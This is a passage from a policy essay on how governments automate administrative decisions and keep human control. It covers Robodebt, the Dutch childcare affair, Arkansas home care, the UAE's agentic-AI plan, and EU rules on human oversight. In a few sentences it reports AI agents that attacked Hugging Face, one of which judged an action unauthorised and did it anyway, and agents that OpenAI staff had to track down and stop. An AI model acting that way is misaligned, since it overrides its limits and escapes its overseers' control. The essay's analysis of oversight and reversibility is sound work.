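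The Council of State abandoned the all-or-nothing reading in October 2019 and later admitted that it had kept that reading for too long. A parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 that parents had suffered an "unprecedented injustice". It blamed ministers, officials, the parliament that had passed the law and the judges who had applied it. The government promised €30,000 to every parent it recognised as a victim and resigned on 15 January 2021. Working out who had lost more than that required checking old files one family at a time, and many parents were still waiting in 2025.

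### Home care in Arkansas

The US state of Arkansas pays for carers who help disabled people at home with washing, dressing and eating. Until 2016, a nurse assessed each person and decided how many hours of care they needed. The state then began using an algorithm that sorted people into groups by their answers to a questionnaire and assigned a fixed number of hours to each group. Nurses still visited people and filled in the questionnaire, but they no longer decided the hours. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh describe this as replacing the nurses, and write that people with cerebral palsy and other serious conditions lost 20 to 50 per cent of their care.

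Legal aid lawyers sued on behalf of people whose care had been cut. The litigation revealed that the software had mishandled some conditions, including cerebral palsy. But the state judge who blocked the system in May 2018 did so because the state had adopted it without properly notifying the public. A court can stop an algorithm on such grounds without understanding how it works, which would be useful with more complex systems. However, the state can start again if it follows the correct procedure, and Arkansas soon introduced a different assessment tool.

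### How long reversal took

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | Arkansas home care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | July 2015 | 2014, for the Eindhoven families | January 2016 |
| End of the disputed practice | November 2019 | October 2019 | May 2018 |
| Time from start to end | 4 years and 4 months | about 5 years | 2 years and 4 months |
| Time from the first known internal legal warning to the end | about 5 years | about 2 years and 7 months | – |
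| What ended it | two court cases and the Solicitor-General's opinion | a change of mind by the highest court, under pressure from parliament and the press | a state judge's order |
| Repair | last payments expected in 2028 | compensation still under way in 2025 | a different assessment tool |

The Dutch dates are the least exact because the strict reading of the law began before the Eindhoven case and some parents lost their benefits before 2014.

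Arkansas may have been quickest because the harm was easy to see. A person who had 56 hours of care one month and 32 the next knew her condition had not improved. An Australian with a debt from five years earlier might wonder whether he had made a mistake on a form, and the notices did not explain the calculation. The Arkansas case was also much smaller, so the state had less money and reputation at stake.

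In all three places, someone outside the agency had to force the change. Journalists made the problem public, but the Australian government kept its scheme running for almost three years after the first wave of press stories. Legislators mattered most in the Netherlands, where two of them persisted until documents came out. Courts were decisive in all three places, but only once a case reached judges who were willing to rule against the state and whose rulings the state could not treat as correcting just one case.

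The agencies could also still do the work without the automated systems. Australian officials had examined payslips by hand until shortly before Robodebt, and Arkansas nurses had set home care hours before the algorithm did. At the Dutch tax office, people had made the decisions all along.

### Whether more capable systems would be harder to reverse

These cases are good evidence against the claim that governments cannot take back what they have automated. Ministers and agencies had effective control of the software throughout and could have stopped it at any time. The recipients, however, had lost control over decisions about their own lives, and for a time Cabinet and the Ombudsman lacked the facts they needed to intervene. The obstacles were dishonesty, the wish to save money and reluctance to admit a mistake, all of which people can overcome and eventually did.

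But the arithmetic error that the Australian government failed to correct for four years was simple enough for a schoolchild to check. Nobody had to interpret a neural network or reconstruct an AI agent's decisions. If a benefit office used a model that weighed hundreds of facts about each person, the warehouse worker's lawyer couldn't show the error in three lines, and the tribunal might not find an identifiable mistake. The Dutch officials who received scores without reasons were already partly in this position.

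More capable software would also avoid some errors. A system that could read payslips and write to employers would have found that the warehouse worker owed nothing, and it could have checked all 866,857 files without taking 43 years. An AI assistant might also have helped him understand the letter and find the tribunal's earlier rulings, if someone had published them. A better system would probably make fewer false demands, but officials and judges would have more reason to trust it, which could make the remaining false demands harder to recognise.

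Adding a person to the process would not be enough. European law restricts decisions made by software alone, but Dutch officials took part in the decisions that ruined families. Those officials needed to know why an application had been sent to them, and they needed time to examine it and a law that let them respond in proportion to a missing €100.

The three cases are also a biased sample, because they are famous only because somebody exposed them and won. A comparison of times to reversal leaves out similar mistakes that nobody has noticed, or that people have complained about for years without finding a lawyer. The average of about four years therefore probably underestimates how long reversal takes in automated administration in general.

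Robodebt was also easy to stop because it only collected old debts. If the same software had paid everyone's benefits, a judge who found it unlawful might well have let it run while the government repaired it, and the government would have had much less reason to hurry.

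## The United Arab Emirates' plan to run half of government on AI agents

In April 2026, the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would handle half of its government's work within two years. The plan covers the whole federal government, whereas Robodebt was a single program in one agency. By 1 December, the government had launched four agents to help officials with office work, and ministers had demonstrated an assistant that the public could use from March 2027. In its official announcements in November, the government repeated the target but gave no figure for how much of the work agents were already doing.

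### The announcement of 23 April

The UAE is a federation of seven monarchies, and the rulers of Abu Dhabi and Dubai serve as its president and prime minister. It aims to move 50 per cent of government sectors, services and operations to agentic AI "for autonomous execution and decision-making", according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. The prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, said AI models could already "run an independent series of actions without human intervention".

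Sheikh Mohammed used that last phrase to describe what AI models can do, and he didn't say that officials would be unable to step in. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, who call the plan reckless, took it as a description of how the government would work. They still had good reason to worry, because the stated aim was for AI to make decisions by itself.

A few people set the project's goals. Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a vice-president and the president's brother, supervises it. Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of cabinet affairs, chairs the task force that carries it out. The government plans to introduce agents in stages and assess their effects before using them more widely. It also plans to judge ministers and agency heads on how quickly they adopt AI, which gives them a reason to rush those assessments.

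### What counts as half

The official wording became more cautious during the year. In May, the task force was working out what the change would require but still wanted models that could make decisions independently, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI*. In August, a senior official, Huda Al Hashimi, used the slogan "Human leads, AI enables", according to ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026).

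On 25 November the Cabinet approved a strategy for the project. Its target was now "models supported by Agentic AI" in half of operations, services and procedures, according to *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) from the state news agency, WAM. The November wording, unlike May's, would cover an official who asks an agent to summarise a file and then decides the case alone. Translation may explain part of the change, since The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026) calls the same technology "assistive AI".

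In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, Mohamed Roushdy, an information chief at Reem Finance, considers the 50 per cent target achievable if it means services that AI assists, especially simple ones with many users. He thinks concerns about trust and accountability still limit fully autonomous decisions in complex areas.

It is also unclear what officials will count. If an agency offers ten services and two of them receive 90 per cent of the applications, putting agents into the other eight would cover 80 per cent of its services but only 10 per cent of its applications.

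### Targets and results

The Presidential Court and the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs each plan to convert 75 per cent of their services or operations to agentic AI, according to Zawya's *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public services*. The Cabinet's November strategy added targets for speed, accuracy, training and security.

| Target | Position in the announcements up to 1 December 2026 |
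|---|---|
| Agentic AI in half of federal sectors, services and operations by April 2028 | four agents launched in May, no share given |
| 80,000 federal employees trained | nine technology companies had joined the training programme |
| At least 90 per cent of agentic AI systems inside secure government infrastructure | Cabinet had approved a shared platform, FedAI, and 17 partners had joined it |
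| Time for operations and for developing strategies cut by at least half | no result given |
| Quality and accuracy of the government's work improved by 90 per cent | no result given |
| All government services available through the public assistant by the end of 2027 | demonstrated in November, first services due in March 2027 |

The accuracy target is hard to interpret. If officials already get 95 of every 100 decisions right, accuracy cannot rise by 90 per cent. The government may mean 90 per cent fewer errors, which in this example would be a fall from one error in every 20 decisions to one in every 200. Measuring that would require knowing how many errors officials make now.

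The four agents from May do modest tasks. The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026) describes one that helps check tax data, another that helps staff buy goods and services, a third that finds information for staff who answer the public, and a fourth that manages IT services and helps fix faults. As described, none of them decides a citizen's case. The tax agent could still influence who gets into trouble if auditors rarely look beyond the discrepancies it finds.

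### How an agent would renew a residence permit

About nine in ten people in the UAE are foreigners, and they need a valid residence permit to stay. The government's public assistant, Mira, is meant to handle renewals for family members. Khaleej Times' *From passports to grades to doctor visits, Mira will handle it all* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a father asked Mira to check his family's passports before a trip. Mira found that a child's passport had expired and filed the renewal. It then renewed the father's identity card and issued a residence visa for the family's driver.

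The steps might look like this for an accountant whose son's permit expires in three weeks. The first three follow the official guide, as Khaleej Times reports it in *UAE's AI agent Mira can carry out govt services for you* (2026). The last two are assumptions about how the residency authority might handle the rest.

| Step | What the agent does | Where a person could intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | notices the expiry date and suggests a renewal | the mother can decline or choose another time |
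| Application | collects records the government already holds and fills in the form | she can review the details and correct mistakes |
| Payment | prepares the fee | she must approve it |
| Assessment | compares the application with the eligibility rules | an official could review it, if the authority has assigned one |
| Outcome | sends the permit or a refusal | an official could reverse a refusal, and the mother could appeal |

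According to Khaleej Times, "the decision and approval remain with the user". This can only mean the decision to apply, since the user can't grant the permit. The promised human checks are all made by the user, and they guard against a wrong form or an unwanted payment. If the authority wrongly refuses the permit, she needs a person there to turn to. The guide mentions only that some procedures may need the authority to intervene.

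Ramos and Stojmenova Duh imagine a migrant worker who loses his right to stay because the system cannot read his employer's filings. A simple safeguard would let the agent approve renewals but require an official to confirm every refusal before it takes effect. If the agent approved 95 of 100 applications, the official would have to read only five files. The agent might also wrongly approve some people, but they would not lose their homes or jobs while someone corrected the mistake.

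Dubai's residency authority already has an assistant, Salama, which was due to start renewing permits through WhatsApp on 7 December. Khaleej Times' *WhatsApp visa renewals, 10-second procedures* (2026) reports that, by the authority's own figures, a renewal takes about a minute and an automated procedure takes 10 seconds, down from 48 hours. An official cannot read a file in 10 seconds, so presumably no official reads the files in these automated cases. But ordinary software can also check an expiry date and a payment that quickly, so the speed does not show that an AI agent made the decision.

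### Stopping the agents and going back

FedAI gives agencies a single gateway to AI models. In principle, officials could use it to block a faulty model for every agency at once. A similar control would have helped OpenAI in July 2026, when staff had to find and stop agents in several places. But if many services depend on the gateway, blocking a model could stop permit renewals and tax audits at the same time. The government would be more willing to block a model if each agency had another way to do its work.

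People can still use the older websites and offices for services that Mira does not offer, but this may change once Mira offers every service. Dubai's residency authority says visits to its service centres have fallen by 70 per cent, and a finance ministry could reasonably question paying for half-empty buildings. If it closed them, a return to human administration would need premises as well as staff.

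The UAE plans to retrain its officials, and Al Gergawi says that agentic AI does not replace people. Even if officials keep their jobs, they may lose the ability to assess a difficult application without an agent. WAM's *In presence of Mansour bin Zayed, UAE government launches partnerships* (2026) reports that the companies that joined the training programme in November include Microsoft, Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services. These companies benefit from teaching officials to use AI and have little reason to teach them to work without it.

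### Staff cuts in the United States

The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages US federal buildings and buys supplies for other agencies, announced in April 2026 that it would automate a million work hours a year, according to Savage Minds' *Ready or Not, AI Government is Already Here*. It had already cut nearly 40 per cent of its staff since October 2024. Both figures are provisional because they come from this commentary rather than an official document.

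A full-time federal employee is paid for about 2,080 hours a year, so a million hours is the work of roughly 480 people. The agency had about 12,000 employees before the cuts, so nearly 5,000 left. The planned automation would therefore replace only about a tenth of the lost working time. The remaining staff or contractors would have to do the rest, or the agency would have to reduce its work.

Losing staff makes it harder to return to human administration, and the difficulty grows the longer they are away. In September 2025, the Associated Press reported that the US General Services Administration was asking hundreds of employees who had managed government workspaces to come back after about seven months. They still knew the buildings and the procedures. After ten years away, many of them would have retired, and the agency would have to rebuild the training as well as fill the jobs.

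An agency that has lost most of its staff is also less free to reject a bad system. A manager with 500 people who can do the work by hand can switch off a faulty program for a month, but one with 50 may keep it running and promise to fix the errors later.

### Albania's AI "minister"

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave the title of minister to Diella, a virtual assistant that he said would fight corruption in public procurement. Diella runs on OpenAI's models and Microsoft's cloud services. Savage Minds cites Besmir Semanaj, an IT specialist who called it "just a chatbot" and said that people did not know what data it relied on or who maintained it. The decree that appointed the cabinet made Rama himself responsible for how Diella worked.

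Diella's title is therefore a poor guide to its real authority. Software that picks which companies to audit could have more authority without any title. The UAE launched an AI adviser for its Cabinet in September 2026, as Al Amir (2026) reports in *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins*. The adviser's influence, too, will depend on how often ministers reject its advice.

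### Applications written by AI

Governments are also under pressure to automate because citizens' use of AI can cause surges in claims and objections. For example, someone who would once have accepted a high tax valuation can now have a chatbot write an objection in ten minutes.

In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) looked for such surges in 12 countries. Starting with 2,288 services, they found 84 potential cases in 11 jurisdictions. For each, they required evidence that demand had changed, a plausible way AI could have caused it, and a statement by officials or a reputable outside source that AI was involved. Some German social courts, for instance, largely attributed a 55 per cent rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims. In some of the German cases, a single letter ran to more than 4,000 pages.

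The study does not establish how much of the increase AI caused. Some of the surges began before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and officials may blame AI for growth that has other causes. They may also miss some AI use, because a long machine-written letter is easier to recognise than a short form that an agent filled in. In 87 per cent of the cases, people used AI to write text and handled the rest of the process themselves, so the surges do not yet show what would happen if agents submitted claims on their own.

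A government can respond by making applications harder or by processing more of them. A fee or a limit on submissions works quickly but deters people who are poor or struggle with forms. Japan blocked some submissions to a public consultation by internet address, and Australia considered charging again for freedom-of-information requests. Hiring staff or redesigning a service takes longer. Governments had introduced AI tools in response to 21 of the 84 cases and had made access harder in 14. Most of the tools handled only one step, such as sorting comments.

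Schmitz and colleagues expect the available responses to stop most surges, because similar measures worked against earlier ones. This weakens the claim that citizens' use of AI will force governments to automate everything, since an office that receives 5,000 machine-written objections can limit how many each person may submit. But the pressure is greatest where such limits do the most harm, as in courts and benefit offices. Automation may be the fairer choice there, because a limit such as a fee may keep out someone with a valid claim.

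If Mira makes applying as easy as the UAE government hopes, officials could receive many more applications. When Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, reports rose by 33 per cent. A surge in applications could give UAE officials a stronger reason to let agents make the decisions too.

### Speed and accountability

The government argues for the plan mainly by saying that people waste time on paperwork. They would no longer have to give several agencies the same documents, visit an office during working hours or know the official name of a service. They could also apply in their own language, which is valuable in a country with so many migrants. Quick permit renewal matters to a worker whose employer will not let him start without a valid permit.

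Omar Al Olama, the minister for AI, adds that governments that adopt agents late risk a "widening capability gap", according to Khaleej Times' *UAE rolls out 4 AI agents to run public services* (2026). This is a weaker argument. A country could fall behind in military technology or AI research, but it loses little if it starts using the same software to renew permits two years after its neighbour, and it might even benefit from the neighbour's mistakes.

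Ramos and Stojmenova Duh object that an agent can repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone notices. If it handles 10,000 applications a day and gets one in 200 wrong, a fault that takes three weeks to find will have affected about 1,000 people. A careless official could not do that much damage in the same time. However, once the fault is found, the agency can correct all the cases together if it has kept the records and is willing to admit the mistake.

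They also argue that nobody can trace a decision once an agent has taken many steps to reach it. This is too general, because developers can make agents record each step, and investigators reconstructed much of the Hugging Face attack from such records. But an agency can trace decisions this way only if it keeps the records and has staff who can interpret them. Jason Truppi, a former FBI agent who founded ForceMetrics, writes in FedScoop's *Agentic AI is coming to government faster than its guardrails* that most US agencies cannot consistently reconstruct what data an AI system used and which permissions it had.

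A third criticism is that automated systems make citizens prove their innocence, as Robodebt did. This clearly applies when software freezes a benefit or cancels a permit. It is less convincing for ordinary renewals, because applicants normally have to show that they qualify whether a person or a machine decides.

The critics' best argument is about incentives. They criticise the government for judging ministries by "speed of adoption" and "mastery of AI", but leave out "quality of implementation", which The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI* quotes from the same sentence. WAM's *Mohammed bin Rashid witnesses launch of new UAE Government services model* (2026) reports that Sheikh Mohammed also told officials in November that the "true measure of success" was people's satisfaction and quality of life. Even so, a minister who delays an agent for six months to investigate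 doubtful refusals will visibly miss a target, and the people she protects may never know about it.

Satisfaction figures may not show the problem either. Dubai's residency authority reports that 98.87 per cent of customers are satisfied with its AI services. The figure could still be that high if the agent wrongly refused one applicant in 200 and every one of those applicants complained.

Most people in the UAE could not vote out the government over such mistakes, because foreign residents have no vote and citizens do not elect the federal government. Appeals therefore matter more than in a democracy, but they do little for someone who has to leave the country before anyone hears the case.

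### Whether AI is a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread slowly, as electricity did, even if the models improve quickly. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electric power because owners had to change the layout of their buildings and the way people worked. Organisations will likewise need time to change their procedures, particularly where mistakes are dangerous. People can stay in control because they choose where to use AI, what access to give it and how to monitor it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect supervising AI to make up a growing share of human work.

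The UAE's first seven months fit the claim about speed. A government with money, modern digital systems and strong central authority announced that AI would make decisions autonomously, but launched four assistants. The state oil company, ADNOC, was already running more than 115 agents in May, which suggests the technology was available and ministries were slower to use it. Manish Ranjan of the research firm IDC told Computer Weekly that the UAE had most of the computing infrastructure it needed, but redesigning processes and policies would take years.

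This evidence is early, because the deadline is April 2028. The UAE can also remove some obstacles that slow adoption elsewhere, since the same government adopts the agents and writes their rules. If, by the deadline, agents were deciding most residence and work permit applications without an official reading the refusals, the claim that institutions adopt AI slowly would look much weaker, at least for governments like this one.

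The claim about control depends on whose control is meant. The Cabinet decides which agents to use and could withdraw all of them in December 2026 with little disruption. The accountant renewing her son's permit has no such choice once Mira is the only way to apply. Slow adoption doesn't protect her if each agency gradually closes its offices, and it may make the change harder to notice. These closures could eventually limit the Cabinet too, because it can control deployment only while it has a workable alternative to the agents.

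In 2028 the government will probably publish the share of services it has converted to AI agents. Outsiders would learn more about human control from how many refusals officials reviewed, how many they reversed, and how long an agency could keep working with its agents switched off.

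## European rules that keep a human in the decision

An EU country that copied the UAE's plan would have to comply with two laws that give people a part in automated decisions. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that software makes alone. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, will require people to oversee the AI systems that matter most to citizens, but in July 2026 the EU postponed that duty. Both laws can put a person into the process, but whether that person has effective control depends on their working conditions, which the laws regulate only loosely.

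### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA case

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a benefit has legal effects, but showing them a shoe advertisement normally has no legal or similarly significant effect.

The article allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when she has explicitly consented, or when a law authorises them and protects her rights. Under the first two exceptions, she can demand human intervention, give her side and contest the result. The third exception matters most to governments. Germany, for example, lets an authority issue a fully automated decision if legislation permits it and the case leaves no room for discretion. Under this exception, the safeguards depend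 largely on what the legislature writes.

An organisation might also try to avoid Article 22 by having a person take the last step. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) dealt with a version of this in *Case C‑634/21* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks. A loan applicant who had been refused by a bank asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave only a general explanation and argued that the bank had made the decision.

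The court held that SCHUFA itself makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which the lender "draws strongly". Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reports that a poor score led to a refusal "in almost all cases", even if people at the bank were involved. Under SCHUFA's reading, the applicant would have had little protection, because the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA, which could, would not have counted as making a decision.

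Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions* points out that the court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies without anyone having to invoke it. This helps people who do not know that software played a part in their case.

The judgment is encouraging for human control because the court looked at what usually happened after a low score and not only at who made the final decision. But the court did not say how strongly a person must rely on a score. A high rate of agreement between officials and a system doesn't by itself show how much the officials rely on it. If the system is right in 97 of 100 cases, a careful official and one who signs everything unread might agree with it almost equally often.

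### Article 14 of the AI Act

The AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
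- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system so that it "come[s] to a halt in a safe state"

Another article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. When a system identifies people at a distance by their faces or other physical features, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although police and border authorities may be exempt. This two-person requirement does not apply to decisions to refuse benefits.

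Human oversight is one of several safeguards the Act requires for high-risk systems. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) lists the others, which include risk management, data quality, record keeping and accuracy. The overseer is there partly to catch problems these measures miss.

Many uses of AI in public administration count as high-risk. The European Commission's *Essential Services* counts among them systems that assess whether someone qualifies for a public benefit, even if they only make a recommendation to an official. A system that flags applications for a fraud check is also high-risk, because the flag can delay or suspend a payment. The risk model in the Dutch childcare affair would fit this description. Some uses in policing and migration are high-risk too, including migration systems that help authorities examine applications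 for residence permits.

A system that only chooses which office should handle an application is outside the benefits category. The Commission also exempts some supporting tools, such as software that translates applications, or that summarises medical reports when the official must still review the relevant information in the originals. This exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, according to the text of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

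The exemption for summaries is risky because a summary that omits one sentence from a specialist's report can decide a claim as much as a recommendation to refuse it can. These systems are exempt from the oversight rules because an official is supposed to read the original report. If she is too busy to read it, the office is relying on a system without the oversight those rules would require.

The Act also applies only to AI systems, which generally excludes software that follows rules written entirely by people. A European version of Robodebt would therefore probably fall outside Article 14, although Article 22 of the GDPR could still apply.

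The duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start in August 2026. The amending law that delayed them took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those that assess benefit claims, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

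Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) says the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish standards that explain how providers can comply. This is reasonable, because a vague duty to make oversight "effective" is hard to enforce. But the delay also lets agencies build their procedures around AI for another 16 months before they have to show that anyone can oversee it. In the meantime, they must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI and comply with the GDPR.

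### One benefit claim under both laws

Suppose a cleaner with a back injury applies for a disability benefit in December 2027. An AI system summarises her 60-page medical file and recommends a refusal, but it has overlooked a specialist's finding that she can't stand for more than ten minutes. The case handler has to deal with 120 recommendations in a seven-and-a-half-hour working day, so she has less than four minutes for each. She reads the summary, finds it convincing and signs the refusal.

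If the software had sent the refusal itself, the office would have needed a law allowing this, unless another exception applied. The signature lets the office argue that the decision was not solely automated. European data protection authorities have tried to prevent this by insisting that human involvement be more than "a token gesture". The cleaner could also cite the SCHUFA judgment and argue that case handlers draw strongly on the recommendation. But the score in that case came from a separate company, so a court would have to decide how far the reasoning applies to an office that uses its own system. She would also need evidence of how the office works, which she is unlikely to have.

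The AI Act would clearly apply because the system evaluates whether she is eligible. The office could still formally meet several of the Act's requirements without preventing the mistake.

| What the laws require | What the office does | Why the mistake gets through |
|---|---|---|
| A person takes part in the decision | A case handler signs every refusal | She has no time to read the file |
| She understands the system's limits | She attends a one-day course | The course doesn't explain which reports the system misreads |
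| She is aware of automation bias | A warning appears on her screen | She sees the same warning 120 times a day |
| She can override the system | The screen has an override button | Overriding takes a written explanation and agreeing takes one click |
| Someone can stop the system | A manager has a stop button | Nobody else is available to decide the waiting claims |

A strict regulator might find that this office had broken the law, since the Act requires oversight to be effective and overseers to have authority and support. But an inspector can confirm that a button exists much more easily than that a tired official would use it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act focuses on providers' duties and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. In the cleaner's case, the context included a daily target of 120, which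 the provider did not set.

She can still appeal. The appeal body could read the specialist's report and grant the benefit without deciding whether the office followed either law. The right to appeal protects her better than the signature did, but only if she uses it and can manage without the money while she waits.

### How well people review automated advice

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stressed that officials should use their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining the term precisely.

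Green concluded that most of the evidence contradicted the assumption behind all these policies, that people can reliably spot an algorithm's mistakes. For example, researchers analysed 42 matches suggested by a live facial recognition system in trials by London's police. Officers judged 26 of them credible, but checks confirmed only eight as correct.

People also make mistakes when they reject automated advice. Judges in several American jurisdictions often overruled recommendations to release defendants before trial, which increased the number of people in jail. Whether a reviewer improves accuracy depends on which decisions they change. If a system gets five of 100 claims wrong, and a reviewer fixes two of those but wrongly changes four correct decisions, errors rise from five to seven.

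Green's evidence dates from 2021 or earlier, before officials had access to systems that could write a persuasive summary of a medical file. In a 2025 randomised trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from one such system, ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored about 73 per cent, compared with about 85 per cent for the others. All of the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically.

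The trial was small and involved doctors rather than benefit officials, but it casts doubt on whether training alone will solve the problem. An official who approves thousands of good recommendations in a row may also be less alert than someone who reads six cases for a study.

In another experiment, published in 2025, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy to make hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. A reviewer sees one applicant at a time, and discrimination may show only when someone compares hundreds of decisions. A better-trained reviewer would face the same difficulty, so an agency also needs staff who analyse its decisions in bulk.

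Some results are more favourable to human reviewers. In 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc reported three experiments in the Netherlands, one with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. This is evidence against a particular tendency to defer to algorithms, but it doesn't show that officials can tell good advice from bad.

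The most encouraging case comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. When a technical fault made the tool show some wrong scores, staff were less likely to follow those than the correct ones. They could compare the score with the caller's account and the family's records. The cleaner's case handler also had such evidence but no time to read it.

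Green wants to replace this reliance on individual reviewers with institutional oversight. An agency would have to explain in writing why it should use an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned human checks work. It could adopt the algorithm only after public review and approval. This would put the hardest questions to people who have months to answer them and can reject the whole system. The process suits stable software better than AI models that change every few months, unless agencies repeat the tests after each major change.

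Even with poor human review, decisions may be no worse than they were before AI. Green accepts that algorithmic advice can make people's predictions more accurate. A benefit office might make fewer mistakes with AI and still be unable to find the ones that remain. Citizens would be better off on average, but the office's staff would have little control over the decisions.

### Whether AI could make government easier to check

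Nicholas Caputo, a legal scholar, argues in a 2026 essay that advanced AI could help outsiders understand what public agencies do. Legislatures, courts and members of the public could use it to examine more decisions than people have time to read. For example, a journalist might give an AI system 40,000 anonymised benefit refusals and find a pattern no claimant could have discovered from her own letter, such as the office turning down people with back injuries far more often when their medical files are long.

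In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, the economist James Broughel (2026) doubts that more capable agencies would be more accountable, because an agency's published reasons may not be the ones behind its decision. If officials keep their old incentives, they may use AI to write better justifications for what they already wanted to do.

His main example is the American procedure for making regulations, in which agencies must invite comments from the public and consider them. It can work well; in a survey of 52 government offices, almost all said comments had led to at least some substantive changes in their final rules. Detailed comments were informative partly because the effort of writing one suggested that the sender had something at stake. With AI, they take almost no effort to write. Even before generative AI was widely available, nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on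 one 2017 proposal were fake, according to investigators in New York. If agencies respond by taking all comments less seriously, people with real knowledge have less reason to write them.

Caputo agrees that agencies need the right incentives and that legal reforms are probably necessary. He adds that legislatures, courts and citizens could create some of those incentives by using AI to check agencies directly. He had warned in his 2025 paper on delegation that people who use AI for governance may be unable to understand the AI's decisions.

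Broughel's objection is strong against scrutiny that relies on written explanations, but weaker when outsiders can test the system itself. An auditor could submit the cleaner's file twice, once with the specialist's finding at the top and once with it on page 43. If the recommendation changed, the auditor would have found a fault, however well written the refusal letter was. This test requires access to the system and its records, which an agency with something to hide will give only if a law compels it.

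### Agents that obey the law

An AI agent is harder for people to check when it takes hundreds of steps between human decisions. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter propose that developers design agents to obey the law even when their users tell them not to. They contrast such agents with an "AI henchman", which is loyal only to its user. They think the requirement is particularly important in government, where obedient agents could replace officials who might refuse unlawful orders.

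The proposal addresses a weakness of Articles 14 and 22, which rely on the overseer wanting the system to behave well. If a minister ordered an agency to stop paying benefits to his critics, an AI agent that refused the order would help where oversight by his own staff might not.

However, an agent can follow the law only as someone interprets it. For years the highest Dutch administrative court accepted the strict reading that ruined families in the childcare affair, so a law-following agent might have applied it without exception. Judges and legislators would still have to correct unjust laws. It is also unclear whether developers can build agents that obey reliably. One of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 judged an action unauthorised but carried it out anyway.

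The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has set up a group of government officials to work out how states should use AI agents. In September 2026 the group published *Governing with agentic AI*, an OECD post that gives the members' own views and isn't official OECD guidance. The members describe agentic systems as ones in which a person sets the goal and the boundaries instead of directing each step. They expect agents to be valuable but think the agents' capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements to govern them.

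That description fits poorly with laws that depend on whether a person is involved at the moment of decision. Suppose an agent asks the cleaner for another document, sends the request to an old address and closes her claim when she doesn't reply within 14 days. Nobody at the office has decided to refuse her. A court could still treat the closure as a decision, since she gets no benefit, but an office that counts only formal refusals as decisions would never send it to a case handler. The limits on such an agent should therefore cover every step that can leave someone without money, whatever the office calls it.

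### Conditions for effective oversight

A case handler needs enough time to reach her own view. If reading a file properly takes 20 minutes, she can deal with about 22 claims a day instead of 120, and the office loses most of what it hoped to save. But the office could concentrate her time on refusals, as the UAE could with residence permits. If the system recommends refusing 18 of the 120 claims, she can read those files in six hours and spend the remaining hour and a half of her day on quick checks of the rest.

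The office should also measure whether the case handler catches mistakes. Many airports test security staff this way by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. A benefit office could mix test files with known errors into her work and make sure that none of them affected a real claim. If she noticed 6 errors out of 20, her managers would know that her signature offered little protection, which they could not learn from the share of recommendations she rejects.

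Competence gives officials only limited protection against wrong AI recommendations. In a 2023 study, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists gave the right assessment about 20 per cent of the time and very experienced ones about 45 per cent. When it was right, both groups were correct about 80 per cent of the time. Having officials record their own view of some claims before they see the recommendation might reduce this effect, and would also keep them in practice.

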